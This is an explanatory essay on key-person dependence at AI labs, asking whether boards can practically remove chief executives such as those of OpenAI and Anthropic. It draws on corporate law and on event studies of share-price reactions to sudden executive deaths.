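# Key-person dependence and the practical ability to remove the leaders of AI labs

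## Why the right to dismiss a leader may not be enough

Key-person dependence is the degree to which a company's value or operation depends on one person or a few people. Business writers more often call this key-person risk. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) cites a definition from *The Economist*, which says the risk arises when "an individual's presence, absence or behaviour disproportionately affects a firm's value". At most companies this is a concern for investors, but at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, it also affects safety. If a lab depends so heavily on its chief executive that the board cannot dismiss them without serious harm to the company, the board has little control over them even if it believes they are reckless.

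Safety oversight at an AI lab consists largely of procedures in which someone has to make the final decision. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. Its recommendations range from approving a release to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from AI, lets the company's leadership approve or reject those recommendations, while a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. In practice, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. However, a memorandum with California's attorney general lets the board committee halt a release even when the model meets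 the company's safety thresholds.

A veto of this kind is useful because dismissal is such a drastic step. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of the policy, welcomed the board's right to reverse leadership decisions because it gave directors "options other than firing the CEO". But each veto applies to only one decision, and the chief executive still hires staff, sets deadlines, allocates computing power and chooses much of what the directors are told. Directors who no longer trust the chief executive's judgement about danger will eventually have to consider a replacement.

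Safety oversight ultimately depends on someone being able to replace the person in charge. If removing the chief executive would wreck the company, the right to do so gives the board little power, even as a threat, because the chief executive can also see that the directors will probably not use it. OpenAI's board did dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

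### The chain of control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Delaware law, under which many large American companies are incorporated, follows this pattern. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", and its officers, including the chief executive, are chosen as the bylaws or the board prescribe.

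Many states expressly let a board fire an officer with or without cause, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning notes, although the officer keeps any rights under an employment contract. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three members of a seven-person board could fire an officer if only four attended the meeting.

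Directors are better protected than executives. Only shareholders, not other directors, can remove a director, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, repeated this rule in 2010 when it struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a company's board. A chief executive who also sits on the board can therefore remain a director after being dismissed as chief executive.

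Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove any or all directors without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. So if the board dismisses a founder who has enough votes, the founder can replace the board, and the new directors can reverse the dismissal.

Some companies give a special body power over who sits on the board. Delaware allows a company's charter to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Under this arrangement at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company.

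Votes need not match ownership, either. A company can issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes, which lets founders keep control after selling most of the business. If founders' shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, a founder who holds all the high-vote stock can outvote the rest with just over one share in eleven, or about 9% of the company. Hamdani and Kastiel report that almost 30% of the companies that went public between 2017 and 2019 had more than one class of shares. Among technology companies that listed in 2021, the proportion was 46.6%.

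Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, defines that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Directors of such a company can count safety as a reason to replace its leader even if doing so costs shareholders money, but this legal form does not change who holds the votes.

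### Four sources of dependence

Leaders become hard to remove for several reasons, and real cases tend to combine them. The most obvious reason is skill and judgement. A chief executive may choose research directions or products better than any available replacement would, or investors may merely think so. Hamdani and Kastiel call leaders with this reputation "superstar CEOs". They take no position on whether the reputation is deserved, because the belief is enough to give a leader power over a board. One of their examples is Carlos Ghosn, who led the Renault-Nissan carmaking alliance for two decades. Shares in both companies fell by a third after the Japanese authorities arrested him in 2018, but the fall is a poor measure of his talent because investors were also reacting to a corruption scandal and to doubts about the alliance.

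Managers can also create this sort of dependence themselves. In work from 1989 that Hamdani and Kastiel cite, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described how a manager can have a firm invest in assets that are worth more under that manager than under the best alternative manager. A board that later wants to replace the manager then faces a real loss that the manager created.

Relationships with investors and governments can also make a lab dependent on its leader. Labs need a great deal of outside money, and the people who provide it may be backing a particular person's promises. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors. The company also warned them that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cause "significant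 reputational harm" however the litigation ends. A lab in that position benefits a good deal if officials trust its leader and suffers if they dislike that person, and a change of government can reverse how officials see the leader.

Staff loyalty can also make a leader hard to remove. It probably matters more at an AI lab than at a mining company, because much of the lab's value lies in the knowledge of people who can resign. If enough researchers side with the leader and resign, a board that wins the vote may be left running a company that has lost much of its value but still owes rent and large computing bills. OpenAI's board came under pressure from employees as well as investors in 2023.

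A leader's skill, relationships and loyal following make removal damaging, but a majority of the votes can make it legally impossible, whatever the leader's value to the company. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, describes a share structure in which Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes the removal clause, under which only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk holds most of the Class B shares. Axios puts his total voting power at 85%, while Fortune (2026) puts it at 79%, compared with 42% of the equity. Fortune also reports a letter in which critics pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself.

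Hamdani and Kastiel exclude leaders with majority control from their account because such leaders' votes would make them powerful even if nobody thought they had any special talent. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has about 60% of Facebook's votes.

Founders can use their reputation to gain voting control. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that founders obtain super-voting shares mainly because investors regard them as critical to the company when it goes public, which is when founders have the most bargaining power. If that is right, the timing matters because reputations fade. Apple fired its co-founder Steve Jobs in the 1980s after he had lost the market's faith, but founders with super-voting shares stay protected from dismissal even after investors stop regarding them as critical. Axios quotes governance experts from Harvard Law School who asked whether Musk would still be the best leader for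 SpaceX at 84.

### Formal power and practical ability

Where no founder holds a majority, the board has the formal power, or legal right, to remove a leader. The difficulty lies in its practical ability to carry out the removal and make it last.

An earlier economics paper, Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, draws a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. It traces real authority to how information is distributed within an organisation. This fits AI labs rather well, since part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about an unreleased model. But information is only part of the problem, because a board could know everything the chief executive knows, judge it correctly, and still fail if the investors and staff leave with the leader.

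Hamdani and Kastiel argue that even independent directors who are wholly committed to the shareholders may hold back when dealing with a superstar chief executive. Such directors know that losing a superstar would hurt the company and that alienating one might too. They may also doubt their own judgement, because the investors who elected them credit the chief executive with the company's success. They keep all their legal powers but are "less likely to use the full measure of their power". If so, adding more independent directors, the usual remedy for a timid board, would achieve little.

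This influence also does not depend on owning much of the company. Reed Hastings held less than 2% of Netflix's shares, yet led the company for many years while it ignored shareholders' demands about its governance. *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise attributes such leaders' authority more to their charisma and the market's view that they are indispensable than to the size of their stakes. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery drew on Hamdani and Kastiel's definition in its January 2024 ruling on Musk's pay at Tesla, when it found that Musk was a controlling shareholder for that transaction. His stake had been about 22%.

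Hamdani and Kastiel name two limits on this kind of power. It tends to vanish when markets lose confidence in the leader, and boards and investors will step in once the leader does the company more harm than good.

Both limits work tolerably well when the complaint is about poor results. By the time a board wants to dismiss a chief executive for losing money, the share price has fallen and investors have usually lost some of their faith, so removal costs less. A safety-motivated removal, the dismissal of a leader because of how they handle the risks of the company's AI, lacks this advantage. The leader may be at the height of their commercial success. The harm the directors fear may fall mainly on people who own no shares, and Hamdani and Kastiel expect shareholders to tolerate a superstar's misconduct towards outsiders as long as it does not greatly reduce the company's value. The case for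 removal is also harder to prove than one based on falling sales, which appear in the accounts. The likelihood of a future catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and the grounds for expecting one may be confidential.

Hamdani and Kastiel were writing about companies in general, and AI labs may differ in a way that helps the board, because some of their staff take the dangers of AI seriously. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic or existential risks exists "within our organization". Staff with such concerns might support directors who explained well why they were dismissing a leader, and loyalty to that leader would then be less of an obstacle than at other companies. It is hard to know in advance how much this would help the board.

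The value a company actually loses when a leader leaves may differ from what directors and investors believe it would lose. Economists can estimate the actual loss, mostly from companies that lost a chief executive without warning. Whether a loss of that size should stop a board that fears for safety from dismissing the leader depends on how likely and how grave the feared harm is, and on whether the successor would run the lab any differently.

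## How a sudden death or exit reveals what a leader is worth

It is hard to tell what a chief executive was worth from how a company fares after dismissing them, because boards usually dismiss people when things are already going badly. If profits keep falling, the cause may be the loss of the leader or the problems that led to the dismissal, and if profits recover, the bad spell may have ended by itself.

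Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated how often chief executives leave when performance is good, and attributed all departures above that rate to poor performance. On this measure, poor performance caused close to half of all departures, though earlier researchers had classed only about 20% as forced. They estimated that poor performance also caused 41% of "voluntary" departures, so studying only those would not exclude its effect.

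The leader may not be to blame for the poor performance. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), which covers 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009, reports that boards are twice as likely to force out their chief executive when their industry's performance falls from the 90th to the 10th percentile. If the industry then recovers, the dismissal will look like a success whatever the new leader does.

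Hayes and Schaefer (1999), in *How much are differences in managerial ability worth?*, argue that managers who leave for a similar job elsewhere should be more able on average than managers who die suddenly, since another firm wanted them. Their departures are therefore weak evidence of what a firm loses when a typical leader goes.

A fatal heart attack or plane crash usually has nothing to do with how the company is doing. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected 449 deaths of serving chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. They classed 152 as sudden, meaning that the executive had shown no sign of poor health. They left out ten suicides because the company's troubles might have contributed. Share returns had not been poor in the two years before the sudden deaths, so there was no sign that business trouble had caused them.

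Random timing does not make the sample representative, however, and the typical company in it was very different from a leading AI lab. Chief executives in the full sample were 62 years old on average and had held the job for an average of 17 years, and half of the companies had assets of less than $92 million.

### The event study

Economists measure the effect of these deaths with an event study, which compares a share's return after some news with the return they would have expected without it. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the procedure, which has changed little since the late 1960s.

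The researcher first finds the day investors learned of the death, which is not always the day it happened. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) found a company that withheld the news for 12 days.

The next task is to establish how the share normally behaves. The usual tool is the market model:

R_it = a_i + b_i R_mt + e_it

Here R_it is the return on company i's share on day t, and R_mt is the return on the whole stock market that day. The coefficient b_i measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, a_i is its average daily return apart from the market, and e_it is the unexplained remainder. Researchers estimate a_i and b_i from earlier prices. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, used the period from 255 to 30 trading days before each death. Ending the period well before the death keeps the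 reaction to it out of the estimate of normal returns.

The abnormal return is the part of the actual return that the model does not predict:

AR_it = R_it − (a_i + b_i R_mt)

The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Jenter and colleagues mostly use a window from one trading day before the announcement to two days after it. The extra days allow for leaks and for news that arrives after the market has closed. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping the window as short as possible. Each added day brings in price movements unrelated to the death.

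Suppose a company worth $20 billion suddenly loses its chief executive. Its past prices give a_i = 0.1% and b_i = 1.5, so its share price tends to move one and a half times as much as the market. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Trading day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 (announcement) | −2.0% | −2.9% | −8.9% | −6.0% |
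| +1 | −1.0% | −1.4% | −2.4% | −1.0% |
| +2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | +2.0% |
| Total | | −4.1% | −9.1% | −5.0% |

The share's daily returns add up to −9.1%, but the model predicts −4.1% because the market was falling. The difference is a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −5%, and 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion.

The researcher still has to check whether an abnormal fall of 5% is unusual for this share. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, and the days are independent, the standard deviation over four days is 2% × √4 = 4%. The CAR is then only 1.25 standard deviations below zero, and the usual test requires 1.96, so the price might well have moved this much without the death.

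With 25 such deaths at different times and an average CAR of −5%, the standard error of the average would be 4% ÷ √25 = 0.8%, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an average that low. MacKinlay thinks that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) likewise treats results for single companies as case studies. This is a problem for a board, which wants to know about one particular leader.

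### What the share price is measuring

The $1 billion in the example is not the leader's whole contribution to the company. Investors compare the company they had with the one they now expect, which will have a different chief executive. Following the reasoning of Nguyen and Nielsen, the loss breaks down roughly like this:

Loss in value = (leader's expected contribution − successor's expected contribution) + transition costs − saving on pay

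Transition costs include the search for a successor and the disruption while the company waits for one. The last term is negative if the successor costs more than the leader did.

A company's market value may therefore barely fall when a very good leader dies. If investors expected the chief executive to add $3 billion over the coming years and expect the same of the deputy, they lose only the transition costs. The company depended heavily on having a leader that good, but not on that particular person.

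The reaction can also be small because the leader was already taking most of the extra value as pay. Jenter and colleagues allow for this in theory but find little evidence of it. In the 48 sudden deaths for which they could compare pay, the median change in annual pay was 0.01% of the company's market value. Whether the successor came from outside and how quickly the company named one (the median was 15 days) also explained little of the reaction. They conclude that the reaction depends mainly on how well investors think the old and new leaders suit the company, though 48 cases is a small sample.

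Comparing a leader with a successor is right for directors considering a dismissal, because they would have to appoint somebody too. But a dead leader cannot fight the decision or take staff with them, and the share price reflects only shareholders' expected gains and losses. If a reckless leader's risks fall mostly on outsiders while the profits go to shareholders, the recklessness will add to the leader's measured value in an event study.

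### When gains and losses cancel

A company's share price sometimes rises when its chief executive dies. Jenter and colleagues take this as evidence that some leaders suited their companies badly or cost too much, since it would never happen if boards always had the best available person in the job at a sensible price.

These gains make the average reaction a poor measure of how much leaders matter. If the chief executives of ten companies die, and five of the companies lose 10% of their value while the other five gain 10%, the average change is zero even though every death changed a company's value by a tenth. Similarly, the 240 unexpected deaths that Quigley and colleagues studied had an average CAR of −0.3%, but the typical share moved by about 5% in one direction or the other.

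Researchers can avoid this problem by dropping the minus signs and averaging the absolute returns, which gives 10% in the invented case. But share prices move every day, so an average absolute return is above zero even when nothing has happened. Jenter and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the average absolute CAR over an equally long window that ends seven days before the announcement. They think the result is probably too low, because companies postpone other announcements when a chief executive dies, which removes some of the normal movement.

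The alternative is to test whether returns are more spread out than usual by comparing their standard deviations between periods. Quigley and colleagues prefer this method because absolute returns have a lopsided distribution, which does not suit the standard test for a difference in averages.

A wide spread shows that the choice of leader matters a great deal at many companies. But a board cannot use it to determine whether losing its own leader would lower the company's value by 10% or raise it by 10%.

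### Where the method goes wrong

Many chief executives die after an illness, and their company's share price may have moved long before the death. In principle, a researcher could measure the price change from when investors first heard of the illness. But Jenter and colleagues could find a first announcement of illness for only 80 of the 274 non-sudden deaths, and even that may have come after the rumours. They note that Apple kept quiet about Steve Jobs's health for months while rumours spread.

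Where the starting date is known, the illness lasted 196 days on average, far too long for a clean measurement. For the invented share above, the standard deviation of the CAR would be 20% over 100 trading days, so an effect of 5% would be indistinguishable from noise. A sick leader may also damage the company while still in office, and staying on is partly a choice. Jenter and colleagues therefore analyse sudden and non-sudden deaths separately.

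Even sudden deaths sometimes coincide with other news, so Nguyen and Nielsen dropped cases in which the company announced something important, such as earnings, a merger or a new patent, between the day before the death and the day after. They also excluded a plane crash that killed the presidents of Danielson Holding and Midland Financial Group, after which the companies' pending merger was cancelled.

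Turbulent markets cause a subtler error. If the true b_i in the example were 1.8 instead of 1.5, the mistake would hardly matter on a quiet day, but on a day when the market fell by 6% it would create a false abnormal return of −1.8%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a well-known study of companies' political connections during the 2008 financial crisis. The apparent effect disappeared when they replaced the standard model with a portfolio of other shares chosen to track the affected companies' past returns. They still consider the standard method reliable for short windows and randomly timed events, a description that fits sudden deaths over several decades but not the exit of one AI leader in a volatile market.

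Sudden deaths are also rare, and many studies have only a few dozen. MacKinlay calculated that if cumulative abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4%, a study of 30 companies has a 28% chance of detecting a true average effect of 1%. Many researchers have enlarged their samples by adding finance chiefs, chairmen and other executives, which probably makes chief executives look less important than they are.

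Investors may also be wrong about what a leader is worth. Rakesh Khurana, a Harvard scholar of organisations, has argued that companies and investors came to treat chief executives almost as saviours. According to the abstract of his *The Curse of the superstar CEO* (Khurana, 2002), this faith exaggerates the effect that leaders have on their companies. Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO* gives his example of the telephone company AT&T, whose market value rose by $4 billion on the day in 1997 when it chose Michael Armstrong as chief executive. An event study of the appointment would have recorded that gain, but Armstrong's expansion into cable television and the internet failed, and by 2002 the shares had dropped to about $10 from a peak of about $64.

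*Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) found that chief executives who won prestigious business awards later performed worse than they had before, and worse than similar chief executives who had not won one.

The best reply to Khurana is how companies perform after these deaths. Jenter and colleagues found that companies whose shares had reacted worst later became less profitable, while those with the best reactions became more profitable. The first group was also much more likely to go bankrupt, be delisted or be liquidated over the next three years. So investors do seem to know which leaders are good for their companies, though they could rank leaders correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them. Even a mistaken reaction can hurt a company that needs to sell shares soon, because it has to accept the price investors will pay.

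### Labs without a share price

None of this works directly for a private lab, because its shares have no daily price. Weekly or monthly prices would be a poor substitute even if they existed. In MacKinlay's comparison, a study of 50 companies has a 94% chance of detecting a 1% effect with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

Private companies occasionally produce a share price through a tender offer, in which the company or its investors offer to buy employees' shares at a set price. That price may date from before the leader left, and only some shareholders are allowed to sell. If the buyers withdraw the offer after a departure, that is bad news, but it does not measure the loss.

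Funding rounds have similar faults. They may be months apart, so a change in valuation also reflects new models, new contracts and the general mood about AI. New investors often receive rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being paid first if the company is sold, so the advertised valuation may overstate what the other shares are worth.

The shares of a listed partner trade every day, but the lab may be only a small part of the partner's value. Suppose a partner worth $3 trillion owns a $100 billion stake in a lab, and the leader's exit cuts the lab's value by 10%. The partner would lose $10 billion, about 0.3% of its value, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily move in its share price. Its shares might rise if investors thought it could hire the lab's departing researchers.

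A stock-market listing, such as the one Anthropic has filed for, fixes this only gradually, because the market model needs a history of prices. For a newly listed company, researchers can assume that a_i is zero and b_i is one, which makes the expected return equal to the market's. MacKinlay recommends this only when necessary because it can bias the result, and the bias could be large for an AI company whose shares swing much more than the market.

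## What executive deaths show about public companies

When the chief executive of a listed American company dies suddenly, the share price falls only slightly on average. Jenter and colleagues collected 152 sudden deaths and have share returns for 145 of them. In the May 2026 version of their paper, now titled *Heterogeneous CEO Death Effects*, the average abnormal return is −1.72% on the day of the news, which is unlikely to be chance, and −1.02% over the usual four-day window, which could easily be chance.

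The new title refers to the wide spread around this average. Over the four days, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%. In an ordinary four-day period shortly before the deaths, the corresponding figures were about 6% each way. Shares rose after 43% of the deaths, although some of those rises were normal price movement.

Other researchers have found averages about as close to zero. Johnson, Magee and colleagues began this line of research in 1985 with *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, which covered 53 deaths, 33 of them of chief executives. They found little effect on the average return but an unusually wide spread of returns. Nguyen and Nielsen studied 149 executives who died between 1991 and 2008, including 81 chief executives, and found an average return of −1.22% over three days, which was again not statistically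 significant.

Etebari, Horrigan and Landwehr (1987), in *To Be or Not To Be*, found that share prices fell for only a day after an executive's death. Over the next thirty days, shares gained after the deaths of chairmen, while the deaths of company presidents had no clear effect. Unrelated news can also move share prices over a month, so the one-day fall is the more reliable finding.

### Young leaders and old leaders

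The small average also hides large differences between types of leader and company. The table gives average four-day returns from Jenter and colleagues.

| Group | Average CAR | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | −3.4% | 78 |
| Chief executive over 65 | +4.4% | 24 |
| Founder under 59 | −5.9% | 22 |
| Founder over 65 | +7.0% | 11 |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% | 46 |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% | 45 |
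| Company listed within about six years | −4.0% | 53 |
| Company listed for longer | +0.7% | 92 |

Investors regret losing young chief executives. Jenter and colleagues suggest that younger leaders may take less of the value they create as pay, and that their companies may have done less to prepare a successor. The gains after older leaders die need a different explanation.

The average return after a death is nearly the same for founders (−1.03%) as for other chief executives (−1.01%), because the losses after young founders' deaths offset the gains after old founders' deaths. Jenter and colleagues think founders have more influence over their companies than other chief executives and are harder to remove, so a good founder can do more for the company and a bad one can stay longer. The founder figures come from only 22 young and 11 old founders, so their exact size is unreliable.

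Length of service helps to show whether the problem is age or entrenchment, meaning a manager's protection from dismissal. After allowing for other differences between companies, Jenter and colleagues estimate a share-price gain of 3.7% when a chief executive aged 62 or more dies after at least 14 years in the job. For chief executives in the same age group with shorter service, the estimated change is −0.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If age alone made leaders worse, share prices should rise in both cases. More likely, boards can still remove an older leader who arrived recently, so the ones who remain tend to be worth keeping.

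Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths*, looked for entrenched managers more directly, by picking out executives who had served for more than ten years and whose companies' shares had done worse than expected over the previous three years. When such an executive died, the shares rose by 6.8%. Age and long service on their own were only weakly related to the reaction. Byrka-Kita, Czerwinski and Gola (2020), in *Are the Key Persons in Companies Also Their Key Assets?*, found the same pattern on the Warsaw stock exchange, where prices fell on average after the deaths of important people but rose when the person was entrenched. However, only eight of the 81 deaths and retirements they studied involved chief executives.

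In Johnson and colleagues' sample, share prices rose 3.5% after founders' deaths and fell 1.16% after the deaths of other chief executives, according to Nguyen and Nielsen. Slovin and Sushka (1993) pointed out that a founder's death may make a company easier to buy, so its shares could rise in expectation of a takeover bid even if the founder had been running the company well. But Jenter and colleagues found no unusual number of acquisitions in the three years after sudden deaths. This counts against the takeover explanation, although investors may have hoped for bids that never came.

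These positive reactions reveal cases in which shareholders wanted a change of leader that the board had not made. The directors may have feared the consequences, been loyal to the leader or been outvoted. A leader's staying in office is therefore poor evidence that the company depends on them.

### Bad leaders or expensive ones

A share price can also rise after a death because the leader was paid too much. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to measure how executives and shareholders divide the value that an executive adds. They estimated how much more each executive earned than was typical for a company of that size in that industry and year. They multiplied this excess by the number of years the executive could expect to stay, about five on average. Then they compared the result with the change in the company's market value after the death.

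Each extra dollar of an executive's expected excess pay was associated with a further loss of about 41 cents for shareholders when the executive died. Nguyen and Nielsen infer that the executive had been adding $1.41, keeping $1 and leaving 41 cents for shareholders, so the executive kept 71% of the value added. For chief executives alone, the share was 65%. If they are right, the fall in the share price understates what a leader produced. A chief executive who kept 65%, and whose death cost shareholders 3.5% of the company's value, would have been adding 10% of that value.

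Other economists have reached very different answers. Nguyen and Nielsen cite one theoretical model in which chief executives capture only 2% of the value they create, and another in which they capture about 20%.

Nguyen and Nielsen conclude that executives whose deaths raised the share price, 42% of their sample, had been taking more than they contributed. Jenter and colleagues' pay data suggest that most of the gain came from investors expecting a better leader, not savings on pay. Before adjusting for the estimated effect of pay changes, a tenth of companies gained at least 6.3%. After the adjustment, that figure rose to 10.1%, because some successors were paid much more than the people they replaced. The adjusted figures cover only 44 deaths.

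### A very large company with a young founder

The evidence is mixed for a leading AI lab. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both co-founders well under 59, which suggests a large loss if either left. The loss would also tend to be larger than average at a lab that had just gone public. But the leading labs are very large compared with the companies in this research, and large companies lose little or nothing when their chief executives die.

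Jenter and colleagues' regressions estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed, so they give a rough idea of how these influences combine. In one regression, the starting estimate for a chief executive under 59 is −4.2%. A recent listing subtracts another 4.9 points, and each doubling of a company's assets adds about 0.8 points. The median company in the sudden-death group had assets of $82 million. A company with $82 billion is about ten doublings larger, which adds nearly 8 points. The total is a loss of about 1%. Adding the estimate for founders, 2.6 points that may well be chance, turns it into a gain of about 1%.

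Very few companies in the sample can have been close to that size, so neither result is a forecast. The calculation mainly shows that the answer depends on whether size protects an AI lab as it protects an old industrial company.

A high valuation may not make an AI lab less dependent on its leaders. Jenter and colleagues suggest that a chief executive's decisions affect more of a small company, and that small companies have fewer people ready to take over and do less succession planning. A large company usually acquires deputies and settled procedures over decades. A lab can reach a huge valuation within a few years, while its founders still make most of the important decisions. It would then depend on them as a small company does, despite having the assets of a large one.

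Investors also value leading labs mostly for their future growth. Among the third of companies with the highest market value relative to their assets, shares fell by 4.2% on average after an executive's death. This effect largely disappears after controlling for company size and recent listing, so it adds little independent evidence.

The figures for young founders and newly listed companies are therefore probably a better guide to an AI lab than the figure for large companies. A loss of 4% to 6% would be painful, but most boards could survive it. However, these figures are averages, and individual returns vary widely around them. Age, length of service, founder status, size and the other traits Jenter and colleagues examined together explain less than 35% of that variation. Investors seem to judge leaders mostly on things these traits do not capture, such as their past decisions, and a board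 would have to do the same.

### What happened to profits

To check investors' judgement, Jenter and colleagues compared each company's performance with that of others of similar size, in the same industry where possible, from the last financial year before the death to two years after it. Performance changed little on average. Return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of assets) fell by 0.1 percentage points relative to the comparison companies, and profit margins fell by 0.5 points.

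Again, rises and falls offset each other in the average. Return on assets moved by an extra 1.3 percentage points up or down, and margins by an extra 3.9 points. Both changes are large compared with the companies' typical return on assets of 6.0% and typical margin of 7.5%. Results varied most after founders died, which fits the view that founders have more influence, good or bad.

Margins moved in the direction the share reactions predicted, falling by about 10 points in the third of companies with the worst reactions and rising by about 4 points in the third with the best. Over three years, companies with the worst reactions failed (went bankrupt, were liquidated or were delisted) 8.5 percentage points more often than comparison companies, while those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

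The failure rates are based on 12 failures among 138 companies. The 8.5-point increase could be due to chance, and a gap as wide as 14.2 points would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence on profits is stronger.

Small companies are an exception because their shares fell the most, but their operating results had not clearly worsened two years later. Investors may have overestimated the damage, or it may have taken more than two years to appear.

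### Deaths and hospital stays in Denmark

Danish records allow researchers to study private companies, which have no share price. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon combined company accounts with the civil register, which records deaths. They found 1,015 chief executives who died between 1994 and 2002. Operating return on assets at these executives' companies fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to their industries.

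The gap closed from the third year after the death, but the companies never made up the lost profit because they did not do unusually well afterwards. The deaths of board members had no reliable effect, and the losses after shocks to chief executives were not confined to small companies. Losses appeared to be larger in fast-growing industries and those with research and development, which is relevant to AI labs.

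It is uncertain why the Danish average is clearly negative while the American one is near zero. Bennedsen and colleagues expect entrenchment to be less of a problem where the owners also run the company. If they are right, fewer of the Danish deaths would have removed a leader the owners wanted gone. The Danish study also includes expected deaths as well as sudden ones, so some of the decline may come from a leader's long illness before death. Bennedsen and colleagues think that including expected deaths makes them underestimate the effect, because some companies had time to prepare.

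They also found that deaths in the chief executive's family reduced the return on assets by 0.7 points, even though the same person stayed in charge. Returns fell most after the death of a child and second most after the death of a spouse. The most likely explanation is that grieving executives gave less time and attention to the business.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studies chief executives who went into hospital. A hospital stay takes the leader away temporarily without replacing them, so the results cannot depend on how good a successor is. Profitability and investment changed significantly during these absences. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing companies and in industries that rely heavily on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

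Those traits fit AI labs well, but the companies in the sample do not resemble AI labs. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes them as nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms. A leader's absence also tests a company differently from a dismissal, because a company whose leader is in hospital has to wait or improvise, while a board that dismisses a leader can give a successor full authority the same day.

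### The case that leaders change little

In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) are more sceptical about the influence of individual leaders. They examined 109 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies and found no unusual changes in operating performance or policy afterwards. In a larger sample, they also could not reproduce the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar's well-known finding that executives who move between companies have large effects on how each one operates.

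Jenter and colleagues agree that average performance does not change, but say this is because gains and losses cancel out. That explanation is incomplete, because Fee and colleagues found that policies did not vary more than usual after departures unrelated to the company's condition. If good and bad changes were cancelling out, the variation should have increased.

Jenter and colleagues' second answer is that Fee and colleagues' sample of 109 deaths is small and combines sudden deaths with those that followed an illness. Including the latter could hide the effect of sudden deaths, since Jenter and colleagues find no consistent increase in variation after deaths that followed an illness.

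The two papers' findings differ more on profits than on policy. Jenter and colleagues found significantly greater variation after sudden deaths in only three of the seven policies they measured: dividends, cash holdings and sales growth. Investment, research spending and borrowing varied no more than expected by chance. A new leader may run the same strategy better or worse without changing how much the company invests or borrows.

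This matters for a safety-motivated removal, which achieves little if the next leader carries on as before. Fee and colleagues did find unusually large policy changes after departures related to the company's circumstances, such as dismissals. The changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards can pick a successor to change direction. But a company in trouble might have changed course under any leader, so the successor may not have caused all of the change.

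### Larger reactions over time

All the sudden deaths in Jenter and colleagues' sample took place by 2012, and chief executives may matter more to investors now. Quigley and colleagues divided a sample of 240 chief executives' deaths between 1950 and 2009 into three twenty-year periods. They measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, from the day of the death to three days later. The average movement was 3.02% in the first period, 5.22% in the second and 7.89% in the third. When falls were counted as negative, the average showed no trend. Investors came to expect a change of leader to have bigger consequences, but they did not become more pessimistic about it on average.

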